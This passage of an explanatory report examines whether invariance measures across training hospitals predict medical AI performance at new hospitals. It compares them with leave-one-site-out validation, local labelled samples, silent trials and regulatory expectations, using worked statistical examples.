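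Restricting a model to causal features excludes the consequences of a disease, such as symptoms, which doctors use to diagnose it. In the diabetes task, Nastl and Hardt's causal features include education and past smoking but not high blood pressure or heart disease, because diabetes contributes to both. In all five tasks with such consequences of the outcome, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new group.

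They also ran IRM, a relative of V-REx and three other causally motivated methods on the eight tasks with enough training groups. None beat a standard model trained on the arguably causal features.

The new groups were often not new hospitals. In the diabetes task, they were people of a different race, and the data on deaths and length of stay come from MIMIC-III, which covers a single Boston hospital. Features that stay useful across patients within one hospital could still fail in another, so these results apply less directly to the question than those of Rockenschaub and colleagues.

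### Were the chosen causes stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the features Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal were often the least stable. They looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models: income, public health insurance and voting. Many of the "causal" features, such as race in the income task and age in the insurance task, had markedly different relations to the outcome in different groups. The relations of many other features hardly changed, so the full models had gained stable information by including them. Either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured factors were distorting the relations.

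This is a fair criticism of the test, but it doesn't show developers how to identify stable features. Nastl and Hardt consulted the literature and a medical practitioner, and they checked that mislabelling a single feature would not change their findings. If experts this careful can't identify the stable features, a developer is unlikely to do better. Also, none of the three tasks in the reply involves predicting an illness.

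Machlanski and colleagues add a simulation that shows when stable features win. The outcome depends on a causal feature x and on other features r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise.

In training, s is 1. The full model predicts better than the model that uses only x if s is still 1 at the new site, but worse if s is −1, because the other features' relationship to the outcome is then reversed.

To compare the models at values of s in between, suppose x and r are independent, r averages zero, and v is the variance of b·r. At the new site, the full model's squared error exceeds the noise by (1 − s)²v, and the causal model's exceeds it by s²v. The two are equal at s = ½. In this setting, the causal model does better once the shortcut has lost more than half its strength, even if the shortcut hasn't reversed.

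In *When Shifts Happen*, presented in 2026, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues offer a different explanation for the success of full models. They point to hidden causes that affect both the inputs and the outcome and are more common at some sites than at others. In medicine, frailty could be such a cause. If nobody records it, a feature that reflects it, such as how often staff turn a patient in bed, can improve predictions even though it does not cause the outcome. The 2025 preprint, *When Shift Happens*, reports that models given such stand-ins lost less performance when the hidden cause became more or less common.

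Their analysis also connects the different kinds of invariance. Write I(A; B) for the mutual information between A and B, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. With features Z, site E, diagnosis Y and prediction Ŷ, they show that

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(Z; Y | E) + ½[I(Z; E) − I(Z; E | Y)] + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | Z)] − I(Z; Y | Ŷ).

Three of these terms measure differences between sites. I(Z; E) is zero when the features have the same distribution at every site, I(Z; E | Y) is zero when their distribution within each diagnosis is the same at every site, and I(Y; E | Z) is zero when the same features mean the same risk at every site. The last two count against a model, as expected, but I(Z; E), which site decodability measures, has a plus sign, so it counts in the model's favor.

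I(Y; Ŷ) covers all the sites together, so it increases when a model tells high-prevalence hospitals from low-prevalence ones, just as the pooled AUROC did in the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. The plus sign is therefore not a reason to build models that recognise hospitals, but it does mean that low decodability alone is not evidence of a good model. Reddy and colleagues also report a "sign consistency" score for how reliably each term behaves as its sign in the formula implies. Across five training methods, the score was 0.89 to 0.94 for the term about equal risk but only 0.19 to 0.36 for the term about decodability.

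They trained the same five methods on each of Nastl and Hardt's feature sets. The table gives the percentage accuracy in new groups.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| GroupDRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The neural network and GroupDRO did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with the full set, so Nastl and Hardt's rule may depend on using models that handle many features well. IRM and V-REx did far worse than ordinary training, both in new groups and in the groups that supplied the training data. In the training groups, IRM was at most 71.2% accurate and the ordinary network at least 80.5%. V-REx with the arguably causal features was more accurate in new groups (63.5%) than in the training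 ones (62.3%), so it would look ideal by a measure of stability despite its low accuracy.

### Whether the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts

The main objection to all these negative results is that the tests may lack the problem that invariance is supposed to solve. It starts from a pattern called "accuracy on the line". When researchers train many models and plot each one's accuracy at the training sites against its accuracy at an unseen site, the points often fall close to a rising straight line. Formally, there is a positive number a such that, for every model,

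|Φ⁻¹(training-site accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(unseen-site accuracy)| ≤ ε,

where ε is small and Φ⁻¹ is a transformation that stretches out accuracies near 0 and 1. The better model at home is then also the better model away.

Harmful shortcuts should break accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that do better at the training hospitals also do better at new ones. The models that rely most on such a shortcut would do best at the training hospitals and worst at the new one. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) used this to test benchmarks in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derived conditions under which results at a new site reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line. They argue that pooled training does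 well on these benchmarks because using shortcuts doesn't lower its scores.

According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the shortcut must reverse at the new site or become much less informative. *Spawrious* (2023) had already criticized specific datasets on similar grounds. For instance, one WILDS set of satellite images tests models on later years without reversing any association from the training data.

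Models that are more accurate at the training hospitals can be more accurate on average at a new hospital but less accurate for some of its patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four chest X-ray collections to separate normal images from abnormal ones, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, from Boston. Accuracy at the training sites had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy in Boston. They then used an optimisation procedure to look for a large set of Boston images on which this correlation was as low as possible. The procedure found a set of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, on which the correlation was −0.60.

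The same search on Camelyon17 found negative correlations of about −0.3 on roughly a quarter of the images from one unseen hospital and 40% of those from another. Some negative correlation is unsurprising because the procedure picks images that produce it, but the researchers also checked the effect on models not used in the selection. The correlation stayed positive on random sets of images and was near zero on the images that most models got wrong. Normal X-rays made up 39% of those selected and 38% overall, so the selection didn't just separate normal from abnormal X-rays. Better models tended to do worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or a widened central chest.

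A correlation shows the direction of an effect but not its size. The overall trend can be positive only if the average gain per image among the remaining 16,433 is more than three times the average loss per image among the 55,000. A model that is 10 points more accurate on the smaller group and 1 point less accurate on the larger one would fit both correlations, and most hospitals would prefer it. MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes the finding this way: some of the best models at one hospital are the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Readers could easily mistake this for a failure on 75% of patients. The more serious concern is that the losses may fall repeatedly on people with the same condition.

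### Whether real hospitals reverse shortcuts

The objection matters only if hospitals that adopt a model differ in this way, and some clearly can. The pneumonia models that Zech and colleagues trained on unbalanced cohorts followed the downward line, although the shortcut only stopped helping at Indiana and did not reverse. Cohen and colleagues found inverted predictions for "infiltration" between two X-ray collections, which is closer to a true reversal, although differences in labelling may have caused it.

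Treatment is another likely source. Londschien and colleagues give the example of drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors give these drugs to the sickest patients, so patients who receive them are more likely to die, but the strength of this association depends on how readily a hospital prescribes them. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods might still be useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and for predicting hospital deaths after a change in the records system. A symptom that is dangerous at home can look harmless in hospital data because patients who have it on a ward are treated promptly. The 2026 version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* recommends looking for naturally occurring upheavals of this sort, such as a pandemic, when building new benchmarks.

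None of this shows how common such changes are. Public datasets come mostly from large, well-equipped hospitals that could share their records, and a widely sold model will reach places that differ more. Still, the clinical comparisons did include harmful differences. AUROC fell by up to 0.21 between intensive care databases and 0.12 for pneumonia between X-ray collections, and the invariance methods recovered little of the loss. If shortcuts caused these losses, the methods failed at their main task, but the cause may instead have been differences in labelling or patient mix, which the methods were not suited to correct.

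Where accuracy on the line holds, hospitals also have less need for invariance scores, because they can rank models by accuracy at the training sites, which developers already report. The correlation of 0.86 among the X-ray models is at least as high as those Grisi and colleagues found for their scores at unseen centres, although the 1,800 models included many weak ones, which makes any ranking easier. An invariance score would be most useful where accuracy at the training sites doesn't predict accuracy at new hospitals. In Zhang and colleagues' planted examples, where that relationship should have broken down completely, training for invariance usually left the shortcut in place.

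## What held-out hospitals and local samples add before deployment

A developer can also measure a model's accuracy directly, at hospitals left out of training or on patients from the hospital that wants to use it. This takes more work than computing an invariance score, because someone has to collect and label the cases, but it requires fewer assumptions.

| Evidence | What it requires | What it measures | What stays uncertain |
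|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance score | Held-out patients from the training sites | How alike the model's features, errors or predictions are at those sites | Accuracy at any new site |
| Leave-one-site-out validation | Labelled data from several sites and repeated training | Accuracy at each site when the model has not trained on it | Whether the next site resembles the earlier ones |
| Unlabelled local data | Images or records from the new hospital | Whether its patients and images resemble the training data | Accuracy there |
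| Labelled local sample | Diagnoses for a few hundred local patients | Accuracy there | Rare conditions and later changes |
| Silent trial | Running the model on live patients without showing clinicians the output | Accuracy and alert rates in working conditions | How clinicians would respond |

### Leave-one-site-out validation

Developers with data from several hospitals can treat each hospital in turn as the new one. Machine learning papers call this leave-one-site-out validation, and biostatisticians call it internal-external cross-validation. With five hospitals it works as follows:

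1. Set aside all the data from the first hospital.
2. Train a model on the other four, using only their data to choose its settings and the cut-off for a positive result.
3. Test the model on the first hospital. Record its AUROC, its calibration, and the shares of ill and healthy patients it classifies correctly.
4. Repeat for each of the other hospitals, training a new model from scratch every time.
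5. Report all five results, including the worst.
6. Train the final model on all five hospitals.

Step 3 lists several measures because AUROC can understate a loss in performance. When Akebli and Della Mea held out one centre at a time in breast tissue data, F1 fell by 7 to 14 points across their ten models, but AUROC fell by only 2 to 4.

The test is only fair if nothing from the left-out site gets into training. Akebli and Della Mea used colorectal data that included slides one centre had scanned on two machines. When they held out one machine's scans, they also removed the other machine's scans of the same slides from the training data. A subtler leak occurs when a developer tries twenty models, picks the one with the best results on the left-out sites and reports those results as its expected performance. Some of that model's lead will be luck, so the developer needs to test it at another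 hospital that played no part in the choice.

Leave-one-site-out validation measures accuracy directly, so it doesn't need the first premise of the argument from invariance, which links the score to the right kind of invariance, or the third, which links invariance to accuracy. It can also reveal failures in models with perfect invariance scores. In the earlier example of brightness and sharpness, a model trained on hospitals A and B used the sum of two shortcuts and passed every invariance test. A model trained on A alone would rely on brightness, which is unrelated to the disease at B, so its AUROC at B would be 0.5, which would immediately alert the developer to a problem.

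But testing on held-out hospitals still requires a slightly different form of the second premise, that what holds across the training hospitals also holds at the new one. A model that used the grain in the images would have done equally well at whichever of the three hospitals with one scanner vendor was left out. It would have passed all three tests and still failed at the fourth hospital.

Some datasets don't record which hospital supplied each image, so whole hospitals can't be held out for testing. For pathology, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) offer a substitute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*. They group the images within each class by feature similarity, then hold out whole groups so that the test images differ from the training images. Average AUROC was lower than with random splits, by 0.02 on one dataset and 0.23 on another. They attribute the larger drop to the random split,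 which put the same patients and slides in both the training and test data and so inflated the baseline. The groups may separate kinds of tissue instead of hospitals. The method is a reasonable stress test, but its results don't predict performance at any particular hospital.

### The chance that a new hospital does worse

Leave-one-site-out validation needs a form of the second premise called exchangeability. This means the new hospital is like another draw from the same pool as the tested hospitals, so nothing known beforehand makes the model more likely to do well or badly there than at the tested hospitals.

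Suppose a developer tests a model at k hospitals and a new hospital then adopts it. There are now k + 1 results. If the hospitals are exchangeable and no two results tie, each hospital is equally likely to have the worst one. The chance that it is the new hospital is therefore

1/(k + 1).

If a new hospital is drawn at random from the same population as the tested ones, the chance that it does worse than all of them is 25% with three tested hospitals, 17% with five and 5% with nineteen. The calculation assumes nothing about how results are distributed, but it doesn't show how much worse the new hospital might be. It is approximate for leave-one-site-out results, because each comes from a slightly different model and the final model is trained on one more hospital than any of those models.

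Nineteen hospitals is more than most medical imaging datasets have, but far fewer than the thousands of training sites required by the theorem of Tsibulsky and colleagues. A guarantee more comparable to the theorem's is 95% confidence that at most 10% of future hospitals will do worse than the worst one tested. Testing one finished model at k randomly drawn hospitals provides this guarantee if 0.9<sup>k</sup> is at most 0.05, which takes 29 hospitals. The theorem requires many more because it covers every linear model, not just one finished model. A hospital that had no part in training or selection therefore provides much more evidence than a training hospital.

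To estimate how far performance might fall at a new hospital, a developer has to assume a shape for the distribution of results across hospitals. Suppose leave-one-site-out validation on five hospitals gives AUROCs of 0.86, 0.84, 0.88, 0.79 and 0.83.

1. The mean is 4.20/5 = 0.84.
2. The differences from the mean are 0.02, 0, 0.04, −0.05 and −0.01. Their squares add up to 0.0046.
3. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.034.
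4. With only five results, a 95% interval extends 2.776 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. This multiplier comes from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom.
5. A new hospital's result varies around the mean, and the mean is itself uncertain, so the 95% prediction interval is 0.84 ± 2.776 × 0.034 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 0.74 to 0.94.

Papers usually report the confidence interval for the mean, which here is 0.84 ± 2.776 × 0.034/√5, or about 0.80 to 0.88. This interval describes the average over many hospitals, so a hospital that reads it as the range of results to expect for itself will be too optimistic. One of the five tested hospitals, with 0.79, falls outside it.

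Testing more hospitals narrows the interval for the mean much more than the prediction interval. With twenty hospitals and the same standard deviation, the interval for the mean would shrink to 0.82–0.86, but the prediction interval would still run from 0.77 to 0.91, because more testing does not remove real differences between hospitals.

AUROC cannot exceed 1, so statisticians often calculate the interval on a log-odds scale and convert it back, which here gives 0.71 to 0.92. Some of the spread between hospitals is also sampling error. If each hospital had tested 100 patients with the disease and 100 without, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.028, most of the 0.034 in the example. The five hospitals might then be quite similar, but the samples would be too small to tell.

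An invariance score has no comparable interval, because the existing experiments cover too few unseen hospitals to build one.

### How much results vary in recent studies

The invented standard deviation of 0.034 is not extreme. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained five models at one South Korean hospital and tested them at another, in Chuncheon, and on MIMIC-IV, an intensive care database from Boston. The three cohorts totalled 157,323 admissions. The table gives AUROC for the models designed to recognise kidney injury at onset.

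| Model | Training hospital | Chuncheon | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked CNN | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 |
| LSTM-Attention | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.956 |
| ITE-Transformer | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| XGBoost | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 |
| Logistic regression | 0.841 | 0.796 | 0.630 |

The best model at the training hospital was also the best in Boston, where its performance did not drop, but it ranked fourth in Chuncheon. A developer who had tested it only in Boston would have had no warning of the 0.143 drop in Chuncheon. For the two simpler models, Boston was much harder than Chuncheon.

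All three neural networks did better in Boston than in Chuncheon at onset, but worse in Boston when predicting 72 hours ahead. How difficult a hospital is depends on the model and the task. The paper's abstract reports an external AUROC of 0.956 to 0.963 for the neural networks, which is the Boston result at onset, and leaves out Chuncheon's 0.818.

Two hospitals can also differ greatly despite having the same equipment. *Persistent Cross-Institutional Domain Shift in Narrow-Band Imaging Classification of Colorectal Lesions* (Nomiya, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained in Sendai, Japan, on images of the bowel taken under narrow-band light, which makes blood vessels stand out. The models sort small image patches into background, two grades of precancerous change, and superficially or deeply invasive cancer. The researchers tested them in Hirosaki, where doctors used the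 same endoscope models and video system.

Accuracy in Hirosaki was 71.1%, but 65% of the patches were background, so always answering "background" would have scored almost as well. Balanced accuracy, which gives each of the five classes equal weight, was 42.2%, compared with 20% for guessing. The models recognised only 3.6% of the patches showing superficially invasive cancer. One visible difference between the sites was in how doctors used the equipment, which a checklist of scanners and endoscopes would not have shown. Highly magnified images made up 21.1% of Sendai's images but only 0.8% of Hirosaki's.

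How much accuracy the models lost is unclear. Their earlier accuracy in Sendai was 88% to 96%, but the researchers had split overlapping patches from the same lesion between training and test data, and they now warn against comparing the figures.

They also measured a form of invariance score, the squared MMD between the two hospitals' features within each class. It was lowest for background (0.047) and high-grade precancerous change (0.048), which the models recognised best, and highest for superficially invasive cancer (0.185), which they recognised worst. Across the five classes, smaller distance and better recognition had a rank correlation of 0.9. This is weaker support for such scores than it appears, because calculating this one required diagnoses from Hirosaki, which could be used to measure accuracy directly. The two largest distances were also for the two cancer classes, which had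 only 11 and 8 lesions in Hirosaki, and patches from so few lesions would look unusual even if the hospitals were identical.

Models can also rank differently at familiar and unseen centres. *Multi-Center Fetal Brain Tissue Annotation (FeTA) Challenge 2022 Results* (Payette, Steger and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms that outline seven tissues in fetal brain scans. The organisers supplied training scans from Zurich and Vienna, then tested the algorithms on new scans from those two centres and from Lausanne and San Francisco. The algorithm ranked second at the training centres fell to seventh at the unseen ones, another fell from fourth to thirteenth, and one rose from sixth to third.

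Some of this movement means little, because the top twelve algorithms had average Dice scores between 0.765 and 0.805 at the training centres (Dice measures overlap with an expert's outline, from 0 to 1), so small changes could reorder them. The typical score also stayed high at the unseen centres, where many algorithms reached about 0.80. But the worst algorithms had median scores near zero there, even though every algorithm had a median above 0.50 at the training centres. A hospital would care much more about avoiding these algorithms than about choosing between the ones ranked second and seventh.

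One team ignored the Vienna training data and did best on Zurich's scans, but did poorly at the other three centres. Leave-one-site-out validation with just two hospitals would have revealed the problem. San Francisco was an unseen centre but not entirely new, because it reconstructed its scans with the same software as Vienna. The overall winner ranked first at both.

Reviews suggest that most losses in performance are moderate and a few are large. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six studies that met its criteria, with a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03. The exception was a model that detects neck fractures on CT. On older trauma patients, it caught about the same share of fractures as before (86% against 85%), but it correctly cleared only 70% of patients without a fracture, down from 94%. The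 paper also cites an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUROC.

*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review by Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani, describes a liver disease model whose performance fell by different amounts in two outside groups. Its AUROC was 0.816 on its original test data, 0.793 in one outside group and 0.746 in the other. The groups used different definitions of the disease, which may explain part of the gap.

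These studies show that a result from one outside hospital is a weak predictor of the result at the next, as the poor agreement between Camelyon17's validation and test hospitals also suggested. None of them shows whether an invariance score from the training hospitals would have predicted the losses. Lee and colleagues and Nomiya and colleagues each trained on data from a single hospital, where such a score can't be calculated.

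### What a small labelled sample buys

A hospital that tests the model on a sample of its own patients needs to assume only that those patients resemble its future ones, not that it resembles other hospitals.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model detects. If it detects 90 out of 100, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 3 points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, from 84% to 96%. Halving that margin takes four times as many cases. If the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 85%, a measured 90% would establish that with 140 cases but not quite with 100.

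An AUROC of 0.84 measured on 100 local patients with the disease and 100 without has a margin of error of about 0.06, while the prediction interval from the five other hospitals had a margin of about 0.10. The 200 local patients therefore give a more precise estimate of local performance than the five other hospitals, however many patients those hospitals have.

Finding the cases can be harder than labelling them. At 5% prevalence, a hospital must go through about 2,000 records to find 100 patients with the disease. Staff can shorten the search by taking known cases from the archive and adding a random set of other patients, but the sample's prevalence then no longer matches the hospital's. Suppose the model detects 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. In a sample that is half ill, 90% of the patients it flags have the disease, but at 5% prevalence only 32% do. The hospital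 must therefore combine the detection and clearance rates from the sample with its real prevalence. Archive cases may also be more obvious than those that doctors see for the first time.

A local sample can improve a model as well as test it. Choosing a new cut-off is often the most useful adjustment, and the simplest. In Lee and colleagues' study, the ITE-Transformer's predictions 72 hours ahead had an AUROC of 0.713 in Boston, so the model could still rank patients to some extent. But at the cut-off chosen in South Korea, it flagged 98% of the patients who went on to develop kidney injury and 93% of those who didn't, which is too many false alarms for clinicians to use. A hospital should set the new cut-off on one group of patients and check it on another, because a cut-off tends to perform better on the cases used to choose it than on new ones.

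Retraining requires more data. In intensive care, Londschien and colleagues found that the best way to use an outside model depended on how many local patients were available. Nomiya and colleagues trained new models, each on about 268 lesions from Hirosaki, starting from a network pretrained on everyday photographs. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to 77.0%, and balanced accuracy from 42.2% to 47.3%. However, the share of patients with deeply invasive cancer whom the models recognised fell from 30% to 16%. The whole Hirosaki collection had only eight such lesions, so the models had few examples to learn from and the size of the fall is uncertain. A hospital with few examples of its most dangerous cases should probably use them for testing rather than for training.

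### Unlabelled data and silent trials

Hospitals have far more unlabelled images than labelled ones, and the unlabelled images can reveal some problems early. Nomiya and colleagues began with a filter, designed in Sendai, that discarded overexposed, dark or blurred patches. In Hirosaki it also removed parts of lesions that experienced doctors could see clearly. Relaxing its brightness rules raised the number of usable lesion patches from 39,859 to 50,064. Anyone could have spotted this problem without labels by counting the patches the filter rejected at each hospital. The difference in magnification was also detectable without labels.

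A hospital can also check how often the model returns a positive result, or train a classifier to distinguish its images from the training images. Either check can reveal a change. But as the lung shadows example showed, unlabelled data can be consistent with both a good model and a bad one, so passing these checks is not evidence of accuracy.

In a silent trial, the hospital connects the model to its live systems but hides the output from clinicians. Staff later compare the predictions with the patients' diagnoses. This tests how the model handles problems that a file of old records doesn't test, such as late blood results, missing measurements, and software that mislabels scans. If the hospital sees 50 eligible patients a day and 5% have the disease, it takes about 40 days to collect 100 patients with the disease.

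Lee and colleagues approximated one part of this by simulation, generating a prediction every 12 hours from old records. At a cut-off of 0.5, the model with the best AUROC at the training hospital raised alerts for over 98.6% of patients without kidney injury. The ITE-Transformer, which ranked third by AUROC there, raised them for 7.1% to 7.6%. Testing each patient at a single moment had not revealed this difference.

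In a silent trial, a correct alert can look like a false alarm, because patients whom nobody suspects of having a disease may never be tested for it. Because clinicians never see the output, the trial also can't show whether they would act on it sensibly or start ignoring it.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the most relevant US document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, as a draft in January 2025 and has not yet finalized it. Its non-binding recommendations cover what developers should submit so that the agency can evaluate a device's safety and effectiveness, and how they should manage risk over the device's lifetime. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the document is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year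 that began in October 2026.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is already final, covers changes that a developer plans in advance and describes in the original application. Such a plan could include adjusting a model to each hospital, which would make it easier to recalibrate locally within the rules.

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for "high-risk" systems. Medical devices that contain AI generally count as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess them, and a political agreement in May 2026 kept this classification, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the duties will apply to these devices from 2 August 2028, later than planned. Developers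 must meet the existing medical device regulations regardless of the delay, and the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from the trade body MedTech Europe describes the two sets of rules as parallel requirements.

Two articles of the Act are relevant to new hospitals. Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the geographical and functional setting where people will use the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. A developer could offer an invariance score as part of the evidence for robustness, but would still need a separate accuracy figure.

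TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers about prediction models, and many medical journals ask authors to follow it. Suleman and colleagues describe it as calling for transparent validation and external testing. Researchers who follow it also explain how they measured differences in performance between groups such as hospitals, and leave-one-site-out validation measures those differences. But TRIPOD+AI is a standard for reporting, so a paper can follow every item and still describe a model that fails at half of the hospitals tested.

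None of these documents appears to count invariance across training sites as evidence that a model will work at a new site, though none prohibits developers from submitting it. All of them focus mainly on measured performance and on whether the test data represent the patients on whom clinicians will use the model. They also cover a device or a study as a whole, so even full compliance doesn't establish accuracy at a particular hospital.

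### What a score can contribute to a deployment file

Hospitals and regulators typically receive a file of evidence about a model before anyone uses it. An invariance score can make that file more useful in three ways.

**Screening candidate models.** A developer can calculate invariance scores without a new hospital, so they can score twenty models in an afternoon and reserve the expensive testing for a few. The pathology experiments support dropping models with very poor scores, such as Hibou-L, but not choosing between models with similar ones. The most accurate model may score low on a task where prevalence differs between hospitals, so a developer should check for this before rejecting a model. The file should list the rejected models and why each was rejected.

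If a classifier can tell which hospital patients with the same diagnosis came from, and the disease was much more common at some training hospitals, the model could have used hospital information to predict the disease, and doing so would have helped it in training. The developer can then test the model on patients the shortcut would get wrong, such as healthy patients from the hospital with the most disease. Poor performance on those patients is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the classifier's accuracy.

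Invariance measurements can help a developer choose which hospitals to test. If a model scores perfectly across three hospitals that share a scanner vendor, that is a good reason to test a fourth with another vendor. If its features differ sharply between two scanners in the training data, a hospital with a third scanner should be a high priority. But hospitals chosen because they look difficult violate the assumption in the calculations above that test hospitals are exchangeable with ordinary ones, so their results are likely to be too pessimistic as a forecast. A developer with enough sites could choose some at random to estimate typical performance and others deliberately to look for failures, and report the two groups separately.

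With the five invented results from earlier, a developer could defend this sentence in such a file: "We rejected one of three candidate models because its features reflected the hospital more than the diagnosis, and when we left each of our five hospitals out of training in turn, the chosen model's AUROC at the omitted hospital ranged from 0.79 to 0.88." The results would not support telling a new hospital that the model will be as accurate there as at the training hospitals just because its features do not reveal which training hospital a patient attended.
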